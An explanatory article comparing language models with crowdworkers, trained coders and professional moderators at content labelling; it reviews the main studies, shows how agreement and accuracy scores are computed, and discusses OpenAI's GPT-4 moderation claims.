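# Language models compared with human raters at content moderation and text annotation

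## What is compared, and how the score is computed

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, pictures and videos may stay on an online platform. Text annotation is similar work done for research. For example, a political scientist who wants to know how many of 100,000 tweets are about immigration needs someone to read and label each one. For a long time, the labels came from people or from statistical classifiers trained on thousands of human labels. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can apply a rule written in ordinary English to a post without needing those human labels first. Since 2023, researchers and companies have been giving models and people the same posts and rules and comparing their labels.

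Many of these studies report that the model beat the humans or nearly matched them. To interpret that result, a reader needs to know who the humans were, how the study scored them, and who decided the right answers. The choice of who decides can favour the model or the humans.

### The common design

A comparison starts with a set of posts, which may be a random draw from everything on a platform, posts that users reported, or an older research dataset. It also needs a written rule for labelling them, which academics call a codebook and companies call a policy. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), an early experiment, shows why the rule's wording matters. One task was to mark tweets as relevant or irrelevant to content moderation. Under the codebook, a tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter had tagged as "disputed" was irrelevant,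 because it was an example of moderated content and did not discuss moderation. A reader who had only the phrase "about content moderation" could easily choose the other label. Policy labelling is the task of deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rule and, if so, which part.

A model and one or more groups of people then label the posts separately. Gilardi and colleagues gave students, online workers and ChatGPT the same instructions. They gave the model each tweet in a new chat session so that earlier tweets could not affect later answers. They gave it no worked examples, a set-up known as zero-shot. Companies do something similar when they paste the policy into the prompt, the instructions a model receives. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes two versions, one with only the policy text and one that adds sample posts that do and do not violate it.

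Last, someone chooses a reference label for each post. The study treats this label as correct and scores every rater, human or machine, against it.

A model and a professional reviewer can judge the same posts under the same rule and still face different tasks. The reviewer often sees more than the post. *Hard Questions* (Silver, 2018), an account of Facebook's review process by its head of operations, explains that reviewers also get the surrounding comments where context matters, because a slur from one speaker can be self-description from another. A model that receives only the text has a harder task. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers rewrite a prompt, score it on a fixed set of expert-labelled items, and repeat until it reaches a target. If the final score comes from that same set, the model has an advantage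 because its prompt was tuned on the test items.

### Which humans

A crowdworker does small paid tasks on an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually with no training beyond the on-screen instructions. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) found that the median wage of 100 Mechanical Turk workers was $3.76 an hour, or $2.83 after counting unpaid time on activities such as searching for tasks. Researchers can screen workers, though some studies may not. Gilardi and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States who held Amazon's "Master" status and had an approval rate above 90%, and they let nobody label more than a fifth of the tweets in a task.

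Trained coders are typically students or research assistants who learn one codebook for one study; Gilardi's team trained three political science students. They cost more than crowd workers and label less text. No codebook settles every case, so they still have to use some judgment.

Frontline moderators review many posts a day for a living. Meta's *How review teams are trained* specifies at least 80 hours with a live instructor, then practice on a copy of the review system, then regular coaching. NYU Stern (2024) found that the large social media companies outsource the vast majority of moderation to other firms. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported a base wage of £65 a month for outsourced Meta moderators in Ghana, and bonuses across the industry that depend on performance targets and can make up a quarter of a salary. Over a full-time month, £65 comes to well under £1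 an hour. That is less than the Mechanical Turk workers made, though the moderators have far more training, so pay is a poor guide to skill here. Moderators have almost no discretion, by design. Silver wrote that, in theory, two people reviewing the same post would always make the same decision. Hard cases go to specialists, and auditors check a sample of decisions every week.

Policy experts are at the top of that hierarchy. Some write the rules, and others are senior reviewers who settle disputes about them (adjudication). Tian and colleagues draw Pinterest's version as a pyramid, with policy writers at the top, then specialists who produce the most trusted labels, then team leads, and the large human workforce and the models at the base. Expert labels are expensive and scarce. Only experts can decide what an unclear rule means or rewrite it.

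"As good as humans" could refer to any of these groups. Matching a crowdworker who is new to the codebook is much easier than matching the person who wrote it. The number of humans also matters. Pinterest scores a single non-expert reviewer and the majority vote of three separately, and a model could beat the first but lose to the second. If one group's labels are the reference, that group has a perfect score by construction, so no model can outscore it.

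### Who decides the right answer

Most academic comparisons take the reference label from human judgement. Either several people label each post and the study uses the majority label, or the study keeps only the posts on which its coders agreed. In Gilardi and colleagues' experiment, "accuracy" means agreement with the trained students, so if two students made the same mistake about a tweet and ChatGPT got it right, the tweet counts against ChatGPT. A human rater can be scored the same way if their own vote is left out of the majority, so that they aren't compared partly with themselves. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which has models rate comments under news articles, picks one of each comment's human raters at random and scores that person against the majority of the others.

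It also matters what those other people were asked. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, separate descriptive labelling, which collects what people think, from prescriptive labelling, which has everyone apply one written standard. In their example, descriptive raters say whether they feel a post is hateful, while prescriptive raters say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech. Platforms need prescriptive labels because they have to enforce one policy on everybody. If a study builds its reference from people's feelings but gives the model a rule, a model that follows the rule faithfully will lose marks wherever the rule leads to a different label.

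A fact about the world makes a cleaner reference. For example, raters might have to guess a sitting senator's party from the text of a tweet. The senator's party is on public record and doesn't depend on any rater's opinion, so a model can beat every human in the study, including the experts. Some moderation questions also depend on facts, such as whether an account holder is under thirteen or whether shoes are counterfeit, but no record shows whether a remark amounts to harassment.

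A platform usually wants to know whether a label matches what the rule's writer meant. Tian and colleagues define a trustworthy label as one that reflects the intent of the written policy, and Pinterest has specialists build a "golden set" of such labels. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a similar procedure. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set from the policy text without seeing the experts' labels. The experts then study the disagreements and clarify the policy, repeating the process as needed. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a policy, but an awkward basis for comparing GPT-4 with human moderators. The experts revise the text until GPT-4 applies it as they do, and human moderators may misread passages that were never tested on humans.

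A policy's intent can also change over time. When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the golden set, because a label that was right under the old policy may be wrong under the new one. Expert labels depend on someone's judgement of the intent, so they can contain mistakes. They differ from other labels mainly in their authority, since a moderator who disagrees with an expert is wrong by definition. Some systems use both expert labels and ordinary reviewers' votes as references. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's tool for measuring how much violating content users see, which has to perform well enough on an expert-labelled set and also stay close to the majority vote of three ordinary reviewers.

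### The arithmetic

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 30 break the rule according to the reference label. A rater flags 40 posts, 24 of them correctly.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 954 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of posts in the sample that really break the rule, here 3%. (Platforms also talk about prevalence, which Dobi and colleagues weight by views, so that a post a million people saw counts for far more than one that ten people saw.)

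Accuracy is the share of all posts the rater got right, which here is 24 plus 954 out of 1,000, or 97.8%. A rater who flags nothing would get 970 posts right and score 97.0%, less than one percentage point lower, so accuracy barely distinguishes a useful moderator from one who does nothing.

Precision and recall look only at the posts that matter. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 24 out of 40, or 0.60. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the rater caught, 24 out of 30, or 0.80. Each is easy to inflate at the other's expense. Flag everything and recall is a perfect 1.0, with precision at 0.03. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

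F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.96 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

The flag-everything rater has an F1 of about 0.06, where an ordinary average of the two numbers would have given a flattering 0.5.

Company reports often add the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the rater wrongly flagged. Here it is 16 out of 970, or 1.6%. The rate can be this low even when 40% of all flags are wrong, because harmless posts are so numerous. The same rater would show higher precision on a sample with more violations.

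Cohen's kappa asks how far two raters agree beyond what luck would produce. In the example the rater flags 4% of posts and the reference flags 3%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would flag a post 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.12% of the time and both would pass it 0.96 × 0.97 = 93.12% of the time, so chance agreement is 93.24%. Kappa is the actual agreement above that level, as a share of the most there could be:

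κ = (0.978 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) ≈ 0.67

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) suggests thinking in terms of disagreement, which is often easier. The rater and the reference disagree on 2.2% of posts, about a third of the 6.8% expected by chance. The rater who flags nothing gets a kappa of zero.

Kappa (0.67) and F1 (0.69) are close because harmless items vastly outnumber the rest. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* shows that in this case kappa's formula reduces to F1's.

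Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa takes each rater's own flagging habits as the baseline, which can penalise two raters for flagging at the same rate. They prefer a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles many raters and missing labels. In the example, kappa and alpha give nearly the same score, but a variant of kappa that defines chance as both raters tossing a fair coin gives 0.96 on the same 1,000 posts. The usual verbal grades need equal care. The scale reproduced in *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* labels anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, and the rater in the example falls in that range despite being wrong on two flags in five.

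Recall can also be imprecise because it is calculated from few posts. In a sample of a thousand, only 30 count toward recall here, so a standard 95% confidence interval around a recall of 0.80 runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.94. A five-point difference in recall between two raters on a sample like this may be due to chance.

Swapping the rater and the reference in the table exchanges precision and recall but leaves accuracy, F1 and kappa unchanged. Those three scores therefore measure agreement between two sets of labels, and they measure correctness only to the extent that one of the sets is correct.

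### Repeating oneself, agreeing, and being right

A rater is consistent if it gives the same post the same label twice. Two raters agree if they give a post the same label. A label is correct if it matches what the rule requires. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, ranks consistency, agreement and correctness from weakest to strongest evidence, and adds that a trusted standard for judging correctness is rarely available; if one existed for every document, nobody would need to code them.

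Agreement and consistency are easily confused when a model is one of the raters. Gilardi and colleagues report "intercoder agreement" for every kind of rater. For the students and crowdworkers, this is the share of texts on which two different people chose the same label. For ChatGPT, it is the share on which two runs of the same model did, so it measures consistency, which is easier to achieve than agreement between people. The experimenter can also make the runs more alike by turning down the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's output.

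A rater who flags nothing is perfectly consistent, and two such raters agree on every post, even though they miss every violation. Tian and colleagues treat high agreement with low correctness as a sign that the reviewers have all misunderstood the policy in the same way and need retraining on that point. A majority vote among three people removes errors that only one of them makes. Three runs of one model are likely to share their misreadings, so a vote among them removes far fewer errors.

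## Academic experiments with crowdworkers and trained coders

Gilardi and colleagues ran their experiment in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later researchers have reused its tweets, extended its design and criticised its pool of crowdworkers. For an earlier project on the public debate about content moderation, the team had already written codebooks, trained students to use them and labelled thousands of texts. They then gave the same work to ChatGPT and to crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk.

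### ChatGPT against Mechanical Turk

The 6,183 texts came from four sources: 2,382 tweets about content moderation from 2020 and early 2021, 1,856 tweets by members of the US Congress, 1,606 newspaper articles about moderation, and 339 English-language tweets from January 2023. The team collected the 2023 tweets in case ChatGPT had memorised the older ones. The simplest task was to say whether a text was relevant. Other tasks were to identify a tweet's topic (from six options), its stance on Section 230 (a US law central to content moderation), and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. Another was to choose from fourteen policy frames.

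Two trained students and two crowdworkers labelled each text. ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, labelled each text four times, twice at a temperature of 1 and twice at 0.2. The team left stance, topic and policy frame for the newspaper articles out of the comparison because they failed to get usable human labels to score against.

"ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks" (Gilardi et al., 2023) compared labels from ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers with those of trained graduate students. ChatGPT matched the students' labels more often than the crowdworkers did on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. It cost about a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price by the researchers' estimate.

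ChatGPT's own scores were less impressive than its 25-point lead over the crowdworkers, which partly reflected how poorly they did. On the yes-or-no relevance question, where random guessing would get 50%, ChatGPT was right on 83% of the congressional tweets, 81% of the newspaper articles, 70% of the older moderation tweets and only 59% of the 2023 ones. Gilardi and colleagues traced the 59% to tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the prompt gave no example.

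The accuracy figures cover only texts on which both students chose the same label, because two conflicting labels give no single answer to score against. The students agreed 79% of the time on average, so the scoring left out roughly a fifth of the labels, presumably the harder ones, as happens in any study that scores only agreed items. It is unclear whether this helped ChatGPT against the crowdworkers. Both were scored on the same reduced set, and ChatGPT's lead tended to be larger on tasks where the students agreed less (a correlation of −0.37, over a small number of tasks).

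The other choice concerns what the team called intercoder agreement, which averaged 56% for the crowdworkers, 79% for the students, and 91% or 97% for ChatGPT, depending on the temperature. The paper reports that ChatGPT did better than the humans on this measure, although ChatGPT was only agreeing with itself. A fair comparison for the 97% would be one student labelling the same tweets twice, some weeks apart, but the team did not run that test. High self-agreement is useful to a researcher who wants to rerun an analysis and get the same data.

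Using the students' labels as the reference probably put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. The students had trained on the codebook, and trained coders tend to pick up shared habits that the codebook leaves out. ChatGPT and the crowdworkers both had only the written codebook, so the choice of reference does little to explain the gap between them.

The raters in this experiment sorted texts, mostly about content moderation, by subject and attitude. Nobody had to decide whether a tweet broke a rule. The experiment therefore didn't test whether ChatGPT moderates content better than people do, although people sometimes take it as evidence that it does.

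### Guessing a politician's party

In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, Törnberg (2023) asked raters to guess a US senator's party from a tweet, and scored their guesses against the senator's actual party rather than students' labels. He used 500 tweets posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half by Democrats and half by Republicans. He excluded retweets, replies, tweets with links and tweets under 100 characters. Some of the remaining tweets were easy to classify, such as those praising Donald Trump, while others were close to impossible, such as one mourning a friend.

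GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled every tweet ten times, five at each of two temperature settings. Ten crowdworkers and two political scientists, neither of whom specialised in American politics, also labelled each tweet.

In Törnberg's first trial, which lacked strict quality checks, the average crowdworker did no better than chance. He then admitted only workers in the United States with Amazon's "Master" status and gave them tweets in batches of 50. Each batch contained four control questions with obvious answers, and he rejected the whole batch if a worker missed one. He also rejected work that passed the controls but was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The new crowd did far better. Its pooled answer, the most common of the ten votes on each tweet, beat both political scientists, and GPT-4 outperformed both them and the crowd.

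The journal version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024), uses three experts with doctorates instead of two and adds two older kinds of classifier, both trained on thousands of labelled messages. One is BERT, a smaller language model, and the other is Naive Bayes, which only counts words. These are the results for the American tweets.

| Rater | Share of tweets right |
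|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Three experts, most common answer | 86.0% |
| Ten crowdworkers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| Average expert | 83.0% |
| Average crowdworker | 80.4% |
| BERT | 80.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 79.2% |

The pooled experts are now ahead of the pooled crowd, the reverse of the 2023 version, but the gap is three tweets out of 500, so neither order means much. GPT-4 leads the pooled experts by 37 tweets, well beyond what chance would explain.

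Törnberg rejected his first crowd sample and recruited a second on the same platform for the same task. The change in screening alone raised the average worker's accuracy from about 50% to about 80%. If he had stopped at the first sample, he would have reported that GPT-4 led by more than forty points instead of thirteen.

Törnberg also examined the errors one by one. He found no tweet on which the human coders agreed on the right party and GPT-4 got it wrong, but the reverse did happen in some cases. For example, eight of ten crowdworkers and two of the three experts attributed a message about Down Syndrome Awareness Month to a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and, when Törnberg asked for a reason, cited the party's pro-life stance. He warns that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact.

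The journal version covers 11 countries, with 500 messages from each except Sweden, New Zealand and Poland, which have 200 each. GPT-4 scored higher than both older classifiers in every country, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Its accuracy was highest in the United States and lowest in Sweden, where politicians on Twitter rarely discuss politics. People labelled only the American tweets, so the study cannot support the abstract's claim that GPT-4 beat human coders across all languages and countries.

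This result favours the model more clearly than Gilardi's, though the tweets date from 2020 and GPT-4's training data may have included some of them with the author's name attached. The task is also further from moderation work. The prompt had no codebook and told the rater to use its knowledge of American politics or, failing that, to make its best guess. That favours a rater with wide knowledge, and GPT-4 was trained on far more text than a person could read. Frontline moderators get the opposite instruction, to apply the written rule and leave their own views out of it. Wide reading helps them recognise a coded slur, but they still need the policy to decide what is allowed.

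### A better-run crowd

Some of the models' lead may have come from badly run crowd work. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier studies had treated crowd work unfairly. Several studies had picked workers by their "Master" badge, which He and colleagues say is known to be ineffective. Researchers had also failed to remove poor workers during the job, which experienced employers on Mechanical Turk do routinely. Some had compared the model with individual workers, although the purpose of a crowd is to combine many answers. Others had used the full answer key to remove bad workers, but no such key exists in a real labelling job.

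Some of this applies to Gilardi and colleagues, who used the badge and collected two labels per text, too few for a majority vote. Törnberg pooled ten votes, but he also used the badge, and his test for whether workers were guessing relied on the correct answers. Using those answers made the crowd look more accurate, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 outperformed them.

He and colleagues then recruited crowdworkers to sort 3,177 segments of biomedical abstracts into five classes: background, purpose, method, finding and other. All the papers dated from 2022 or later, after the model's training data ended. Workers needed at least 3,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98%, and they had to watch a tutorial and label a practice abstract before starting. The team aimed to pay $10 an hour. They released the work in four batches, checked ten abstracts from each by hand, and removed workers who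 were careless or seemed to be spamming. The 415 participants each used one of two screen designs, and each segment received 20 labels per design.

A pathologist who had helped write the labelling scheme provided the reference labels. She is the closest equivalent in these experiments to a platform's policy expert, because she knew the intended meaning of unclear instructions.

Despite this care, the raw results were poor. Most workers scored between 20% and 30%, while random guessing among the five classes would give 20%. A simple majority vote of 20 labels scored 47.7% on one design and 44.2% on the other. GPT-4 scored 83.6% with the same instructions and no worked examples.

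More sophisticated ways of combining the workers' labels closed most of the gap. The most successful was a version of the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates which workers are accurate without using an answer key. It guesses every label, checks how often each worker matches those guesses, then recomputes the labels with more weight on the workers who match often. It repeats this until the labels stop changing. With this method, and without the labels of workers the team had removed, the crowd reached 81.5%, two points below GPT-4. The difference was small but statistically significant.

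The 81.5% is a best case. He and his colleagues tried 48 combinations of eight pooling methods, three ways of treating removed workers' labels, and two screen designs. They needed the pathologist's answers to tell which combination was best, so an ordinary employer with no answer key could not have known which to choose. The same pooling method scored 51.7% on the same screen design when they kept the removed workers' labels, and about 67% on the other design whether or not they kept them.

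In the experiment, a doctoral student in informatics who knew the scheme well labelled the whole set alone with 85.9% accuracy, slightly higher than GPT-4's. When the team added GPT-4 to the crowd as one more worker, two of the 16 combinations they tried beat GPT-4 alone, the better one with 87.5% accuracy. The crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else, so each could correct some of the other's errors. Accuracy generally fell as more crowdworkers were added, so the gain did not come from having more labellers.

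The 40 crowd labels for an abstract cost $16.94 on average, against 61 cents for GPT-4. These results answer the fairness complaint only in part. The crowd came much closer to the model than the 25-point gap in Gilardi and colleagues' study would suggest, but this took skilled management, 20 people per item and some luck with the statistics, and the crowd still did worse than one attentive person who understood the scheme.

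### One word in the prompt

A model's answers vary with the wording of the request, just as crowdworkers' answers vary with how a researcher runs the task. In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo whether each of 234 German-language website texts was news. He wrote ten versions of the instructions and ran each version ten times at each of two temperatures, which produced 46,800 answers. He measured agreement between the sets of answers with Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is the usual minimum for reliable data.

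Repeating the identical prompt at the low temperature gave an alpha above 0.9, in line with the high self-agreement that Gilardi and colleagues found. Agreement was much lower when the wording changed. Two of Reiss's prompts differed only in that one said "classify" and "classification" where the other said "rate" and "rating". Agreement between them never exceeded 0.6, even when he ran each prompt ten times and took the majority answer. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, the average alpha between single answers was 0.43, and the lowest was 0.24.

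The 97% self-agreement in the earlier experiment applied to one wording of the prompt. A second team that phrased the same codebook slightly differently might have got noticeably different labels from the same model, and rerunning the original prompt would not have revealed this.

Reiss did not test human coders. He thought that swapping one word would hardly have troubled them, which is plausible, but Törnberg objected that without a human comparison nobody can say whether ChatGPT was less reliable than they were. The texts were also messy, full of menu items and other leftovers from web pages. When Reiss tried some of his worst prompts on GPT-4 by hand, he got much more consistent answers. In Törnberg's journal version, GPT-4's alpha on the American tweets was 0.982 across small changes in the instructions. The figures for gpt-3.5-turbo are now out of date, but Reiss's recommendation to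 check a model's labels against human ones before relying on them is still easy to follow.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

All of these comparisons assume that the crowd's labels come from people. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives reason to doubt this. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and received 46 distinct summaries. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones, using examples from before and after ChatGPT existed, and recorded the workers' keystrokes as a check. They estimated that workers had used a language model to produce between 33% and 46% of the summaries. Because the sample was small, the confidence intervals for these two estimates together span about 20% to about 60%. The keystrokes were consistent with the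 classifier's results, which labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that the prevalence of language model use was around 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models and making them harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut use by about half.

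By 2025, the share of crowdworkers who appeared to use language models depended heavily on the marketplace. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a rival service aimed at academics, requiring an approval rate above 98% on both. Based on pasted text and respondents' own admissions, they suspected that 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used a model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The samples were small, at around 50 people each, and the detection method can miss model use or flag it wrongly, but no plausible error would explain such a large difference.

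Researchers have noticed. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed people who work with crowdsourced data, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen signs of model use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may simply have missed it. Most of the 44 threw out the suspect answers, but about one in seven kept some in the data with no special treatment. (Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

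All of this evidence concerns writing. Labelling is different, because clicking "relevant" takes a second and workers have little reason to hand it to a model. A click also has no prose style for a detector to recognise. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension check, which resembles a labelling task. Three current chatbots passed it easily, but only 67% of the suspected model users got it right, against 91% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin guess that these people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. If crowdworkers treat labelling jobs the same way, their labels will contain errors from ordinary carelessness but will be no closer to a model's than before.

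If workers do copy a model's labels, the gap between crowd and model narrows when both are scored against a separate reference, but the model's score rises when the crowd's labels are the reference. In the second case, the model is partly being compared with a model's output. Törnberg ran his crowd in early March 2023 and argued that few workers were using models by then. For another study, he and colleagues collected labels that August and September, when many more workers could have been using them. But most of those workers scored between 20% and 30%, so few can have been copying GPT-4.

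### Repeating the experiments with current models

The models in the early experiments are now obsolete, and researchers have repeated some of that work with newer ones. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight recent low-cost models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, label Gilardi and colleagues' tweets. They mainly wanted to know whether researchers could save money by putting many tweets into one prompt without making the labels worse. Six of the eight models could label up to about 100 tweets at a time while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy.

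Pipal and colleagues' results also show how much cheap models have improved. On the relevance question, where gpt-3.5-turbo had scored 70% on the older moderation tweets, every model outside the OpenAI pair stayed above 83% even with 1,000 tweets in a single prompt, the hardest setting in the study. The comparison is loose, because Pipal and colleagues gave the models worked examples, which the 2023 experiment deliberately left out. The labels have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. On the other hand, Pipal and colleagues scored against a version of the labels in which the coders had settled their disagreements, so the contested tweets counted too. The whole project produced over 960,000 labels for about $152, less than a fiftieth of a cent per label.

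For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) hired new crowdworkers and did not treat any label as the reference. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes or gun control, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models, the newest from April 2026, labelled all the texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, who are doctoral students, also labelled them all, working separately and without discussing hard cases. They then tested whether a model agrees with a person as often as two people agree with each other. If it does, a disagreement between a model and one person is little evidence of which of them is wrong.

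On the seven tasks where the authors agreed most with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, agreed with them at an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the authors' average alpha was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also tended to disagree with the authors on texts that the authors disagreed about. On the first seven tasks, a model matched a given author about 89% of the time when the other two authors agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they did not.

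Nakamura and colleagues then tested whether the instructions had caused the low agreement. They took a task on which the three authors had reached an alpha of only about 0.27 and rewrote its codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the authors rose to 0.64, and several recent models scored between 0.54 and 0.64 when compared with them. Two small, older models did worse than before, apparently because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

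The crowdworkers again came last, agreeing with the authors less than the recent models did on both the clearer and the less clear tasks. The team recruited 165 people through CloudResearch Connect, another marketplace, with copy and paste disabled and several checks for bots. Each person labelled 20 texts from one study. Half of these were texts the models had disagreed on most, so the workers were scored on a harder mix than a random sample would have given them.

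Nakamura and colleagues conclude that label quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. Their human standard was three intelligent people who had read the codebook but had no training, practice round or discussion. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more, but they left out training because it would have given people information that the models lacked. That is fair for a test of who reads instructions better, but a research team deciding whom to hire would train its coders. On one of the 14 tasks, spotting emotive rhetoric, the authors' own alpha was slightly below zero. They agreed no better than chance, so matching them on that task doesn't show that a model codes well. The team also drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models tested, and checked them against the original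 articles. This probably matters little, because they got the same main findings when they repeated the analysis with original codebooks from three papers. Whether this level of agreement justifies replacing a coder is a separate statistical question.

Models can still fall short of better-prepared humans. In *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026), two people and GPT-5.4 applied a detailed linguistic labelling scheme to the same material. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78. GPT-5.4, one of the models that had done about as well as the doctoral students, agreed with each of the two people at 0.60. A third person as well prepared as the first two would presumably have agreed with them at a level much nearer 0.78.

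## Company tests against professional moderators

Most of the evidence about professional moderators comes from companies, because companies employ the moderators and own the policies. Three companies have described tests in some detail. Each chose who would decide the right answers, and each had a stake in the result. OpenAI sells access to GPT-4, the model it tested. Zefr sells advertisers a service that keeps their ads away from unsuitable videos. Pinterest buys labels in bulk and saves money whenever a cheaper label is good enough.

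### GPT-4 against two groups of moderators

On 15 August 2023, OpenAI announced that it was using GPT-4 to develop and apply its own content policies. It also published a chart comparing GPT-4's labels with those of two groups of human moderators. Pool A was experienced and well trained, while Pool B had received only light training.

Press accounts agree that the well-trained moderators (Pool A) did best, but disagree about whether GPT-4 outperformed the lightly trained ones (Pool B). Semafor, which had interviewed OpenAI's head of safety systems, Lilian Weng, reported that it did, as did VentureBeat. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finds GPT-4 can improve online platforms' content moderation efforts* (2023), the model "can outperform" them. But The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that the lightly trained group was level with GPT-4,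 and that the well-trained group led in every area tested, often by a small margin.

The result is better read as a tie between GPT-4 and Pool B. McKay's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation* reproduces what appears to be the chart's caption, which describes GPT-4's labelling quality as "similar" to Pool B's and both as lower than Pool A's. The wording is almost certainly OpenAI's own, because McKay's sentence contains two phrases that SiliconANGLE quotes from OpenAI, "light training" and "experienced, well-trained human moderators". Dave Willner, who had recently left OpenAI as head of trust and safety, was also cautious. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation*, he said that GPT-4 was probably not more accurate than he was, but called it "competitive for at least some categories" with the median working moderator.

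The text of OpenAI's post does not give the number of test items, the length of the "light training" or the source of the reference labels for this comparison. The length of the training matters most for interpreting the tie. Meta gives its reviewers at least 80 hours of training with an instructor before they start. If Pool B had about as much, GPT-4 matched newly trained frontline moderators, which is a much stronger result than matching people who had much less training and were not yet ready for the job.

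OpenAI had a reason to want a good score. The post invites anyone with paid access to its models to build the same system, and Weng told Semafor that she hoped more platforms would moderate this way. This incentive makes the company's admission that GPT-4 did worse than experienced moderators more believable.

### Revising the policy around the model's mistakes

OpenAI's method relies on policy experts to revise a rule wherever they and GPT-4 disagree about a labelled example. Search Engine Journal's *Can GPT-4 Reduce The Human Cost Of Content Moderation?* describes an example from the announcement. An expert had labelled an item K3, for promoting non-violent harm, but GPT-4 had decided that it did not violate the policy. When the expert asked why, GPT-4's explanation showed that it had not counted property theft as a non-violent harm. The policy was unclear on this point, so the experts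 could clarify it.

Rewriting a rule with a particular item in view is useful, but that item is then no longer a fair test of GPT-4. The usual precaution is to keep some labelled items out of the editing and use them once, at the end.

OpenAI's post mentions no such set. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes similar work on the classifiers that enforce the company's usage rules. OpenAI had GPT-4 classify "test sets" according to a content taxonomy, then used the items GPT-4 misclassified to find gaps in the taxonomy. Using a test set this way makes it part of the drafting process. OpenAI may still have used fresh items to compare GPT-4 with Pools A and B, but it gave no sign of this. GPT-4's tie with Pool B could therefore be partly due to the drafting loop.

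A clearer policy also helps human moderators, so the advantage is smaller than it first looks. However, the experts chose which passages to clarify by looking at GPT-4's errors.

Techdirt also objected that nobody can tell whether GPT-4's explanation of a label is the real reason for it. This is less of a problem for editing a policy, because the experts can change the text, run the item again and see whether the label changes. A false explanation would waste some of their time, but they would usually notice a bad edit.

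OpenAI also suggests that platforms with a lot of content could train a much smaller model to imitate GPT-4's labels and use it for most of the work. The smaller model would need to be tested separately, because GPT-4's score doesn't measure how well the smaller model performs.

### Videos that advertisers want to avoid

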